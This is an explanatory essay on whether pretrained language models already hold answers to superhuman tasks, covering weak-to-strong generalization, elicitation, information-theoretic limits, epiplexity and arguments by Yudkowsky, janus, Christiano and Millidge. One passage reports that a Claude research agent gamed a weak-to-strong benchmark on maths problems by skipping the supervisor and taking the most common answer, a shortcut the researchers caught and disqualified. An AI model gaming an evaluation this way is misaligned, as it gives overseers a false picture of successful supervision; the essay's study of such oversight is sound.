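# Do pretrained AI models already contain the answers to superhuman tasks?

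## The question and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous collection of writing, nearly all of it by people, adjusting the program until it is good at predicting what comes next. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether such a program can come to hold knowledge that none of those people had. If a model eventually helps to settle an open question in medicine, for example, the answer may have been in the model, in some form, since its training on human text ended, or it may have had to come from somewhere else, such as a new experiment. The disagreement matters most to people who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because their job would be different in each case.

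### How developers train a model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights, and training changes them. Training has several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes.

In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The whole body of data is the corpus. What comes out is a pretrained model, or base model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining tries to make small as

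L = −E [ Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), P is the probability the model gave to that token after seeing everything before it, and E is an average over passages. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the penalty for that token is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains each token the model has to predict. The penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true. Knowing how the world works and knowing which mistakes people tend to make both lower the penalty, but only where they improve the prediction.

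A base model continues a text but does not readily follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or radiological images for a radiology model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. Sometimes the reward comes from people. They compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the main model then trains against the reward model's scores. This method usually subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model, which keeps the adjustment modest. For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can decide the reward instead.

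According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The later training may have added new abilities or brought out ones the models had already gained in pretraining.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use or report what it already knows. A well-chosen prompt may be enough, or it may take a little fine-tuning or a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the model's internal activity. "Knows" here means that the weights encode the information in a form that can affect the output, and it doesn't imply awareness. Teaching and eliciting can look the same from outside, because both may consist of a training run after which the model does better.

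### Supervisors who cannot check the answer

People can oversee a model's training only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning relies on the example answers being right, and reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people seeing which of two answers is better. Huang and colleagues point out that neither condition holds once a task is too complex for experts to label and the model is better at it than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

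A task is superhuman if no human can give its answer or reliably check it. These two conditions often occur together, but a task can meet one without the other. For example, nobody has the time or computing power to find the prime factors of certain 600-digit numbers, but anyone with a laptop can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Conversely, an engineer may correctly judge that a large program has no security holes but have no way to confirm it. Much of the existing work on helping supervisors keep up with capable models relies on answers often being easier to evaluate than to produce. Superhuman tasks don't offer that advantage, because people can neither produce the answers nor reliably evaluate them.

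### A small model in the supervisor's place

Superhuman tasks are hard to study because, by definition, nobody can check the answers. Burns and colleagues got around this by setting up an analogous situation with tasks whose correct answers they knew. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one.

They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task, which gave them the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labelled fresh examples, mistakes included, and the researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on that task. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

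PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 80%. The student has gained 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 67%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would stay at 60% and have a PGR of zero.

Copying is, after all, what the student's training literally rewards, and with unlimited data a student should end up reproducing its supervisor exactly. In the experiments it mostly did not. The team used base models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining computation by up to seven orders of magnitude, and students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. This is weak-to-strong generalization. How much of the gap they closed varied a good deal:

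- On 22 sets of language questions, covering things like ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero under the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% where supervisor and student were close in size.
- On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, it was usually around 10%.

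The last of the three figures is the most discouraging, because predicting preferences is the task closest to what human overseers of a chatbot do. Simple changes helped in some settings, but no single method worked in all of them. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between supervisor and student was largest.

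Burns and colleagues propose that a student model can be more accurate than the labels it trains on because it doesn't need to learn the task from its supervisor. On their account, a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of, say, positive and negative reviews, and the labels, though often wrong, are enough to indicate which concept to use. Training only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". This fits rather well with their finding that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

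*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better support because its experiment varied the pretraining itself. The researchers took hundreds of snapshots of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining, and trained each on the flawed labels of a weaker model. The earliest snapshots (roughly the first 15 of 154 for Pythia) did not show weak-to-strong generalization. Later ones did progressively better and then levelled off. Snapshots also tended to do better when a simple probe could more easily read the relevant concept from their internal activity. These results are what one would expect if the labels select knowledge that pretraining supplied. However, the tasks were judging which replies are helpful and which are harmless, and people already know and write a great deal about both.

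On a truly superhuman task, nobody could compute the PGR or notice that it was low. The score depends on the strong ceiling, which stands for everything the large model knows. The researchers find that ceiling by training the model on correct answers, and a truly superhuman task would have none to train on.

More recent work shows that both good and bad scores can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of the company's Claude model, working as research agents, reached 0.97 after five further days. On mathematics problems, however, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and skipped the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified that entry, which would otherwise have looked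 like successful supervision. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, it brought no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, attributes this to the base model, whose own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking the model was too crude. They may be right, but a failed elicitation looks much the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or the knowledge is just hard to elicit.

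### What the student may have read before

Burns and colleagues raised the most serious doubt about their own analogy, which they called pretraining leakage. Their large models were pretrained on an immense amount of human writing, and the test questions were ones that humans can answer. SciQ, one of the language datasets, consists of simple science questions, and they think it highly likely that similar questions appeared in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. Other tasks may have appeared in online forums or under a slightly different description. In those cases, the student model has already been trained on examples of people performing the task well, so the weak labels need only draw out what it has learned.

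No document shows anyone exercising a superhuman ability, so a model would have to acquire it indirectly, as a by-product of predicting other things or through reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that such latent abilities may be harder to elicit, and that its results may therefore be too optimistic. It presents this as an intuition, and its one direct test of the idea, in image recognition, gave encouraging results.

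The doubt has persisted since 2023. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) dropped the weak supervisor's labels altogether and reported results that matched or exceeded those from human supervision. Wen and colleagues took care that memorised pretraining data could not simply solve their test sets, which addresses the crudest form of leakage, but the tasks are still ones that people can do. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tried elicitation methods on less tidy data, such as data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. Such features hurt the performance of all the prompting and probing methods in the study, which concluded that tests on idealised datasets may have made earlier methods look better than they are.

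### Two views of where superhuman answers come from

On one view, the training text implies far more than it states. It includes laboratory results, case histories, market prices and the moves of chess games. To predict these well, a model has to learn something about the processes that produced them, even if no author understood those processes. The prediction task does not limit the model to the ability of the people who wrote the text. A good enough predictor would therefore finish pretraining with knowledge that no person has, and the remaining work would be to elicit it.

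The elicitation hypothesis of Burns and colleagues is close to this view but narrower. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also contain knowledge of whether the code follows the user's instructions. Because this knowledge is about the model's own work, one can accept their argument and still doubt that any pretrained model contains, say, the cure for a disease.

The opposing view is that training on human data is not enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot capture them. Silver and Sutton, both reinforcement learning researchers, propose that AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They are also wary of relying on human judges, because a system rewarded only for what already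 looks good to people cannot learn strategies whose merit people fail to see.

Which view is right may depend on the task, so supervisors would like to know which applies to the task they have. If the knowledge is in the model when pretraining ends, they only need to draw it out, and the model doesn't change while they study it. Before anyone relies on the model, they can ask it the same question in many ways, look for inconsistencies and probe its internal activity. This is still difficult, because training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot observe, is an open problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem formally.

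If a pretrained model lacks the knowledge for a superhuman task, questioning it won't produce that knowledge. The knowledge will come later, from experiments or long computations, and supervisors will have to judge findings that may arrive faster than they can follow the work behind them. People can still understand what Anthropic's research agents did and why, but the company warns that later models' ideas could become much harder to verify, amounting to an "alien science".

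## Four ways an answer can be related to training data

People who say that a pretrained model already contains an answer may mean that the model has read it, that the model has worked it out, or only that somebody could work it out from what the model has read. These are different claims and need different evidence. Together with the case in which the corpus leaves the question open, they give four kinds of answer:

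- A stated answer appears in at least one document of the corpus. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C at normal pressure, and many reference works print the figure.
- A represented answer appears in no document, but the model has inferred it and encodes it in its weights. Suppose the corpus mentions a city only under a code name, and each of several documents gives its distance from one known city. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third picks one of them. A model that put the distances together during training, as some models have done in experiments, holds the city's identity as a represented answer.
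- A derivable answer follows from the corpus, but someone or something still has to do the computing. A 600-digit number printed in some document fixes its own prime factors completely, whether or not anybody can find them.
- An undetermined answer does not follow from the corpus at all. Suppose nobody has tested a certain compound for toxicity, and everything chemists have published is consistent with its being poisonous and with its being harmless. Then somebody has to run a test.

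Whether an answer is stated, derivable or undetermined depends only on the corpus, but whether it is represented also depends on the model. One model may combine the distances to the code-named city during training, while a smaller one stores them separately and works out the city only when asked. A model can also lack a stated answer, for example if the sentence appeared once in the training data and the model did not retain it.

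Derivable and undetermined answers are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. A compound's toxicity follows from published laws of physics, but deriving it by simulation would also require an accurate description of the body, including proteins that nobody has characterised yet. Computing cannot supply those details if the corpus lacks them. Often the corpus only partly settles a question. Data on similar compounds may make it 80% likely that a compound is toxic, but a test would still be needed to be sure.

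### Why computing seems to add nothing

On the standard mathematical accounts of information, a derivable answer is hardly different from a stated one. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss gives one bit and a foregone conclusion gives none. The average over all outcomes is the entropy:

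H(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces, on average, one's uncertainty about W. Let W be some fact about the world, X some data that depend on it, and Y anything one can compute from X without looking at W again. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

For example, if two different number plates would produce exactly the same blur in a photograph, no software can tell from the photograph which one was in front of the camera. The same limit applies when X is the corpus and Y is the trained model, so training cannot give a model more information about the world than the corpus carried.

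In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others found a way to measure the information in a single string of symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Information* has the example of 1100100100001111110110101010001000100001, which looks like forty coin tosses but is the beginning of π in binary, so a short program can print it. Here too processing adds almost nothing. For any computable function f,

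K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that does not depend on x. Now let x be the 600-digit number, and let f be the instruction to try one prime after another until one divides it. That instruction takes a few lines of code, so the factors contain at most a few lines' worth of information beyond the number itself. If each factor has 300 digits, the program has roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes to get through, but K takes no account of running time. Formal mathematics comes out as nearly empty for the same reason. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post on the subject, explains, a short program could generate every possible string of symbols and keep those that the proof checker Lean accepts.

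The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relation between information and computation as an open problem, because whether computation creates information depends on how information is measured. Deterministic computation creates no information by Kolmogorov's measure, but it does by Leonid Levin's, which also counts running time. Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time, which comes to about 40 bits for a program that runs for a trillion steps.

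### Information for an observer with limited computing

An intercepted, encrypted message may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but be useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to argue that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, saying that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The difference matters little here, since both papers allow that a decrypted message is more useful than an encrypted one to anyone with an ordinary computer.

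Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a fuller theory on this point. They give the observer a fixed budget of T computing steps and look for the shortest two-part description of the data X. The first part is a program P that runs within the budget and assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second part is the actual data, in a code based on those probabilities. If P* is the program that makes the total length smallest, then

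S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

The length of the program, S_T, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The length of the second part, H_T, is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to the observer.

The string 010101… has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and next to no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than guessing. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, since the seed determines everything, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, since no observer with a realistic amount of computation can recover the seed. This assumes, as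 most of cryptography does, that such generators exist. So a deterministic computation can produce a great deal of apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues argue, using three apparent paradoxes, that computation can produce structure as well.

The first paradox is that deterministic processing cannot create information, yet people learn new things by calculating. The team tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three rules that are equally short to write down. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, and the networks learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data were pure noise to them. Under rule 54 their predictions improved slowly but steadily,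 and they learned a good deal of structure. On this account, AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and by playing itself, also acquired information that computing had produced.

The second paradox concerns order. In Shannon's theory, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X, because H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y). But predicting the product of two large primes only requires multiplying them, while predicting the primes from their product requires factoring it. Finzi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games written with the final position first. The position-first games were harder to predict, but the models extracted more structure from them. After fine-tuning, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but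 the position-first models were clearly better at judging how far ahead one side was.

The third paradox bears most directly on superhuman answers, and one experiment suggests that a model can learn to do more than imitate the process that generated its training data. Imitation seems to be the limit because the best possible prediction of some data uses exactly the probabilities of the process that generated them. If it were, a model that learns from human writing should not surpass the people who wrote it. In the experiment, the team ran rule 30 for four steps, deleted up to five cells of the starting row, and trained networks to predict the result cell by cell. The program that generates the data only applies the rule and deletes cells. To predict the result well, a network has to work out the missing cells from the part of the result it has already seen, which the program never does. The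 networks learned to do this, though the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells.

### The Game of Life

The other counterexample to the third paradox is emergence. The standard illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

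Three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid become a vertical row after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. The next step turns the row back. Anyone who has noticed this alternation knows that the row will be vertical after 1,001 steps, without simulating each step. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after 400 steps it will be 100 cells away both horizontally and vertically, provided it meets nothing. Simulating those 400 steps on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells would take 400 million cell updates.

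The rules of the game don't include gliders, and an observer with enough computing power can predict what happens by applying the rules at every step. An observer with less power does better by learning a catalogue of common patterns, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. The catalogue is longer than the rules, so the epiplexity is higher for the weaker observer. A network that has learned the catalogue contains structure that appears nowhere in the program that generated its data. Learning has changed the behaviour of gliders from a derivable answer to a represented one in that network.

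Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they observed the effect in rule 54. Networks that had to predict a row 64 steps ahead directly extracted more and more structure as their compute grew. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that wrote out intermediate rows gave a shorter total description, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had enough compute to learn the simple rule and no longer needed the catalogue.

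### How much structure there is in text

Human writing has no short rule that anyone could run to produce it, so researchers can only estimate how much structure it contains. They do this by tracking a network's errors during training. If the errors fall quickly and then stop, or never fall, the data has little structure that the network can learn. If they keep falling for a long time, the network is learning more structure. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small pictures, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Web text had the highest epiplexity and chess the second highest, although structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information in all three.

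They also extrapolate to larger models. For a fixed dataset, the estimated epiplexity approaches a ceiling as compute increases, and only more data can raise that ceiling. With their constants for language, the ceiling for a trillion tokens is about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, and doubling the text would raise it by about 64%. These figures are rough, since the method behind them tends to give estimates several times higher than the team's more rigorous one. The figures also cover only what training to predict the text can put into a model's weights, and someone could still compute more from the same text afterwards.

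Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is useful for a particular question. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, say its link to performance on new tasks is largely untested. They trained small models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tests, which is encouraging but rests on only five data points. When they chose training text for its epiplexity, average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.5% in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 42.2% to 43.3% in one with 1.3 billion. These gains are small, and the tests cover subjects such as common sense and simple science.

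### Extraction cost

A derivable answer may take a second to compute, or it may be beyond what any computer can work out. A represented answer is encoded in the model, but the model may seldom output it. An answer's extraction cost is the information and computing that someone has to supply from outside to get it out of a model.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in a million samples. Each bit of information can halve the number of candidates, so singling out one in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The model supplies the candidates, but those 20 bits must come from another source. Generating a correct answer takes a million samples on average, and about three million for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, but this score doesn't include the work of finding the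 successful attempt.

Getting the 20 bits needed to pick out one correct sample in a million is easy for some questions and impossible for others. A computer can quickly discard wrong prime factors, but candidate drugs have to be tested in a laboratory. On a superhuman task, there may be no way to recognise the correct sample. Picking the most common answer could still work if the wrong answers were so varied that none came up as often as the right one. That would take a great many samples, and one would have to trust that the most common answer is correct.

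How far one could get without the model also matters. A coin answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so getting the right answer from it takes only one bit of help, even though the coin contains no information about the answer. If a chemist is looking for one compound among a billion, blind guessing takes 30 bits. A model that names the right compound once in a million tries reduces this to 20, so it contributes 10. But if 20 bits of help are enough to get a correct proof that takes 10,000 bits to write down, nearly all of the proof came from the model.

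Fine-tuning is another way of supplying information, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count the bits. Before each training example, one records how many bits the model in its current state would need to encode the correct label. From the sum one subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

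EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for input xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the weights just before that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The difference, the excess description length, is the information that the model took from the labels and can use elsewhere. For random labels it is about zero. But a single example can provide many bits. If a model has a million equally plausible rules for a task, and each gives a different answer to one question, then the answer to that question identifies the rule and provides about 20 bits. The model can then apply the rule to any number of new cases. A large improvement from few bits suggests that training elicited something the model already had, while a large improvement from many bits suggests that training taught it something new. This picture is idealised,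 and the number of bits depends on the training method as well as the model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a cruder but more practical test. The researchers fine-tune only a small random fraction of a model's parameters, typically for 100 steps, and compare the result with full fine-tuning and with control models that they believe lack the behaviour. If this limited fine-tuning produces the behaviour much more easily than it does in the controls, the model probably had it already. Both methods need correct examples, as does the strong ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiments, and a superhuman task lacks them.

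### When a model can be said to know

Logicians have long had trouble with facts that an agent could derive from what it knows. In the usual formal models, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so anyone who knows a number also knows its prime factors. One of the four remedies they examine, algorithmic knowledge, counts an agent as knowing only what it can compute by its own methods. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of 1591. Most people would say they don't know its prime factors, although they could find 37 × 43 in a few minutes by trying the first twelve primes. The paper also notes that people may know a fact when asked one way but not another. The same is true of language models.

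A sensible test for supervisors is whether someone who lacks the answer could give the model the help it needs. If rephrasing the question or running an easy check is enough, it is fair to say that the model knows the answer or can at least find it. That is much less fair if someone has to pick the correct answer out of a million, and only a person who already had it could do so. A device that prints random six-digit numbers will produce the code to a given safe about once in a million tries, but nobody would say that it knows the code. A burglar with enough time could still use the device, because he could find the right number by trying each one on the safe.

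### Different examples on each side

Much of the disagreement about superhuman answers comes from people having different kinds of answer in mind, and each side can be right about its own examples. Silver and Sutton's examples of what human data cannot capture include both new theorems and new technologies. A theorem follows from axioms that mathematical texts already state, so its proof is derivable even if nobody has yet done the computing. A technology that depends on how an untested material behaves is undetermined until somebody tests the material. People who reply that text implies far more than it states are usually thinking of cases like the code-named city.

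The data processing inequality also applies to some kinds of answer and not to others. It is no argument against a model proving new theorems, because the axioms leave no uncertainty for a proof to remove. It is a good argument against the claim that a model found the toxicity of the untested compound by analyzing the corpus for longer. The Game of Life is not a counterexample to that argument, because its rules and starting position determine everything that happens afterwards.

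Some of the disagreement is real. Nobody can tell from the question alone whether the cure for a certain disease is implicit in published results or depends on a fact that no one has measured. If it is implicit, people can still disagree about whether pretraining has already combined those results, and about how much computation it would take to combine them later. A derivation that needs 10²⁹⁷ steps is as far out of reach as an answer the corpus does not determine. Even when an answer can be derived in principle, an experiment can be easier, just as it is usually quicker to boil a liquid than to calculate its boiling point from quantum mechanics.

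## The case that predicting text produces knowledge beyond its authors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued in 2023 that a model trained to imitate human writing can become more capable than the people who did the writing. He based this argument on the difference between writing a text and predicting it.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

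People who write can put down whatever they like, but a predictor earns nothing for a continuation that merely sounds human. It has to predict the words that actually came next. Yudkowsky gives examples of texts that are much harder to predict than to write:

- A web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply, but the model has to factor.
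- A scientific paper describes an experiment and then its results. The researchers only had to look at what happened, while the model has to forecast it. The same goes for a news story about an event that nobody saw coming.
- A chess beginner overlooks a threat. To predict this well, a model has to recognise the threat and also know what kind of player would miss it.
- An author spends days on an essay. The model has to predict each token in a fixed and fairly small number of processing steps.

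The gains from greater ability can be large. A model that can only guess the digits of a prime factor gets a penalty of about 2.3 per digit, or roughly 690 for a factor of 300 digits. A model that could factor the product would get almost none. Pretraining therefore continues to reward improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote its text, and a perfect predictor would need abilities that none of them had. In the experiment by Finzi and colleagues, networks showed the same effect on a small scale when they learned to work out the deleted cells of a cellular automaton.

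This refutes the claim that imitation must stop at human level, but it does not show how far any real model will get. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that a task can be extremely hard without making whoever attempts it good at it. One of them imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the rounds has done nothing impressive.

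The list of primes is a weak example for the same reason. Such lists make up a tiny share of the corpus, and a model that gets slightly better at factoring still cannot predict any digits of a 300-digit factor, so training does not reinforce small improvements. By contrast, a model that gets slightly better at chemistry can predict experimental results slightly better, which lowers its penalty. If pretraining does produce knowledge that no author had, it is most likely to do so in subjects like chemistry, where partial understanding improves prediction.

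### What the whole corpus implies

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus made the broader claim that a model such as GPT-3 is a simulator, which learns the rules by which texts tend to continue, much as a physicist might learn the laws by which a physical system changes. Given an opening, it can generate characters, arguments and events that appear nowhere in the corpus. The characters may be clever or foolish, and their abilities don't show everything the model can do. Janus concludes that the most a model could learn from a corpus is the structure of the world that all the texts jointly imply, which may be far more than any one author knew.

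Janus's main example is the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past attempts at a task, each labelled with how well it went. Even if the attempts are random and mostly poor, when a user asks for one with a high score, the model can combine parts of different records into an attempt better than those it learned from. Similarly, if chess records give the winner's name before the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins and may get stronger play by White. This method is unreliable because White also wins when Black plays badly.

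Janus's limit describes an ideal predictor, which would know answers that can be derived from the corpus but not those the corpus leaves undetermined. Janus concedes that the knowledge may be hard to extract, and warns against simply asking a model for an article from the distant future that contains the solution to an open problem. A model with limited computing power would probably do better to generate the investigation step by step than to produce its conclusion at once.

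### Averaging out errors

A model can also surpass the people it imitates simply by making fewer of their individual mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small models to predict the text of the game records. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, the site's starting rating for new players. Nobody showed the models a board or gave them the rules.

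The effect depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. If P(y) is the probability the model gives to move y, then at temperature τ it plays y with probability

P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ P(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves y′. Suppose that in some type of position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among six worse moves. A model that has learned these habits perfectly gives the best move 40% and each of the others 10%. At a temperature of 1 it plays exactly as well as the players do. At 0.25 it plays the best move about 98% of the time, because the mistakes are spread out and the good choices coincide. Lowering the temperature works rather like a majority vote. It backfires when people share a mistake. If all the players fell for the same trap 60% of the time, the model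 at 0.25 would fall for it about 84% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model cannot beat its best source without such a change in temperature. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. In games against the chess program Stockfish, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, where a typical player might have blundered.

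The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The team found less variety in those players' moves, and suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Even the successful models played only at a level that many people reach. The paper warns that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

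In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before, and had simulated experts write about them. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right but made different errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet the model became nearly perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This is probably how a chatbot knows more about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky combined than any one person does.

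In both experiments the corpus contains the right answers, and the model succeeds by producing them instead of the wrong ones. The hardest experiment used questions that no expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a singer was born and another might know who founded that town, but no expert knows who founded the singer's birthplace. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, yet it answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which names occur together. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of training examples that combined facts, reaching 34% with all 80,000. Rephrasing the separate facts in varied ways raised it to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the name of the town, it got more than 60%.

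These results give the first view some support, but they also show how much a model can fail to infer from facts it has learned. Abreu and colleagues add that their three kinds of improvement do not include discovering new skills.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting thought

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agrees with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would be much smarter than a human. In his reply, he asks whether the models that come before that point will do their most useful thinking in order to predict what people write, or by predicting how people think.

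One test would be to give a model the beginning of a news story and ask for the outcome in two ways. The model could predict the rest of the story directly, or it could predict the reasoning of a person trying to work out what will happen and take that person's conclusion. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expects each method to be better in some respects. Models have learned a lot about how news stories go that no person could put into words, but he thinks imitating human reasoning will be more useful for most economically important tasks.

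The experiment with the fictional facts fits his expectation, since accuracy rose from under 40% to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. But the model was small and the task was artificial, and its single forward pass may have been too short to look up two facts in a row.

If Christiano is right, much of what a model learns from a corpus is how to derive answers. It could still go beyond human knowledge, because it can apply those methods faster, for longer and to more material than any person. Its supervisors would be better off than if the answer came straight from the weights, since they could at least try to follow the steps.

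### Knowing an answer and predicting it

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge objected to the idea that better prediction leads to superhuman answers. He argues that pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of text on the internet, which contains no superhuman answers. His example is alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Suppose a pretrained model had somehow found the solution, and a user asked it to continue a text that begins "The solution to alignment is". The model would also have learned that people have not solved alignment and often write that they haven't. Its best prediction would therefore be something a person might plausibly write there, and giving the real solution would be a prediction error.

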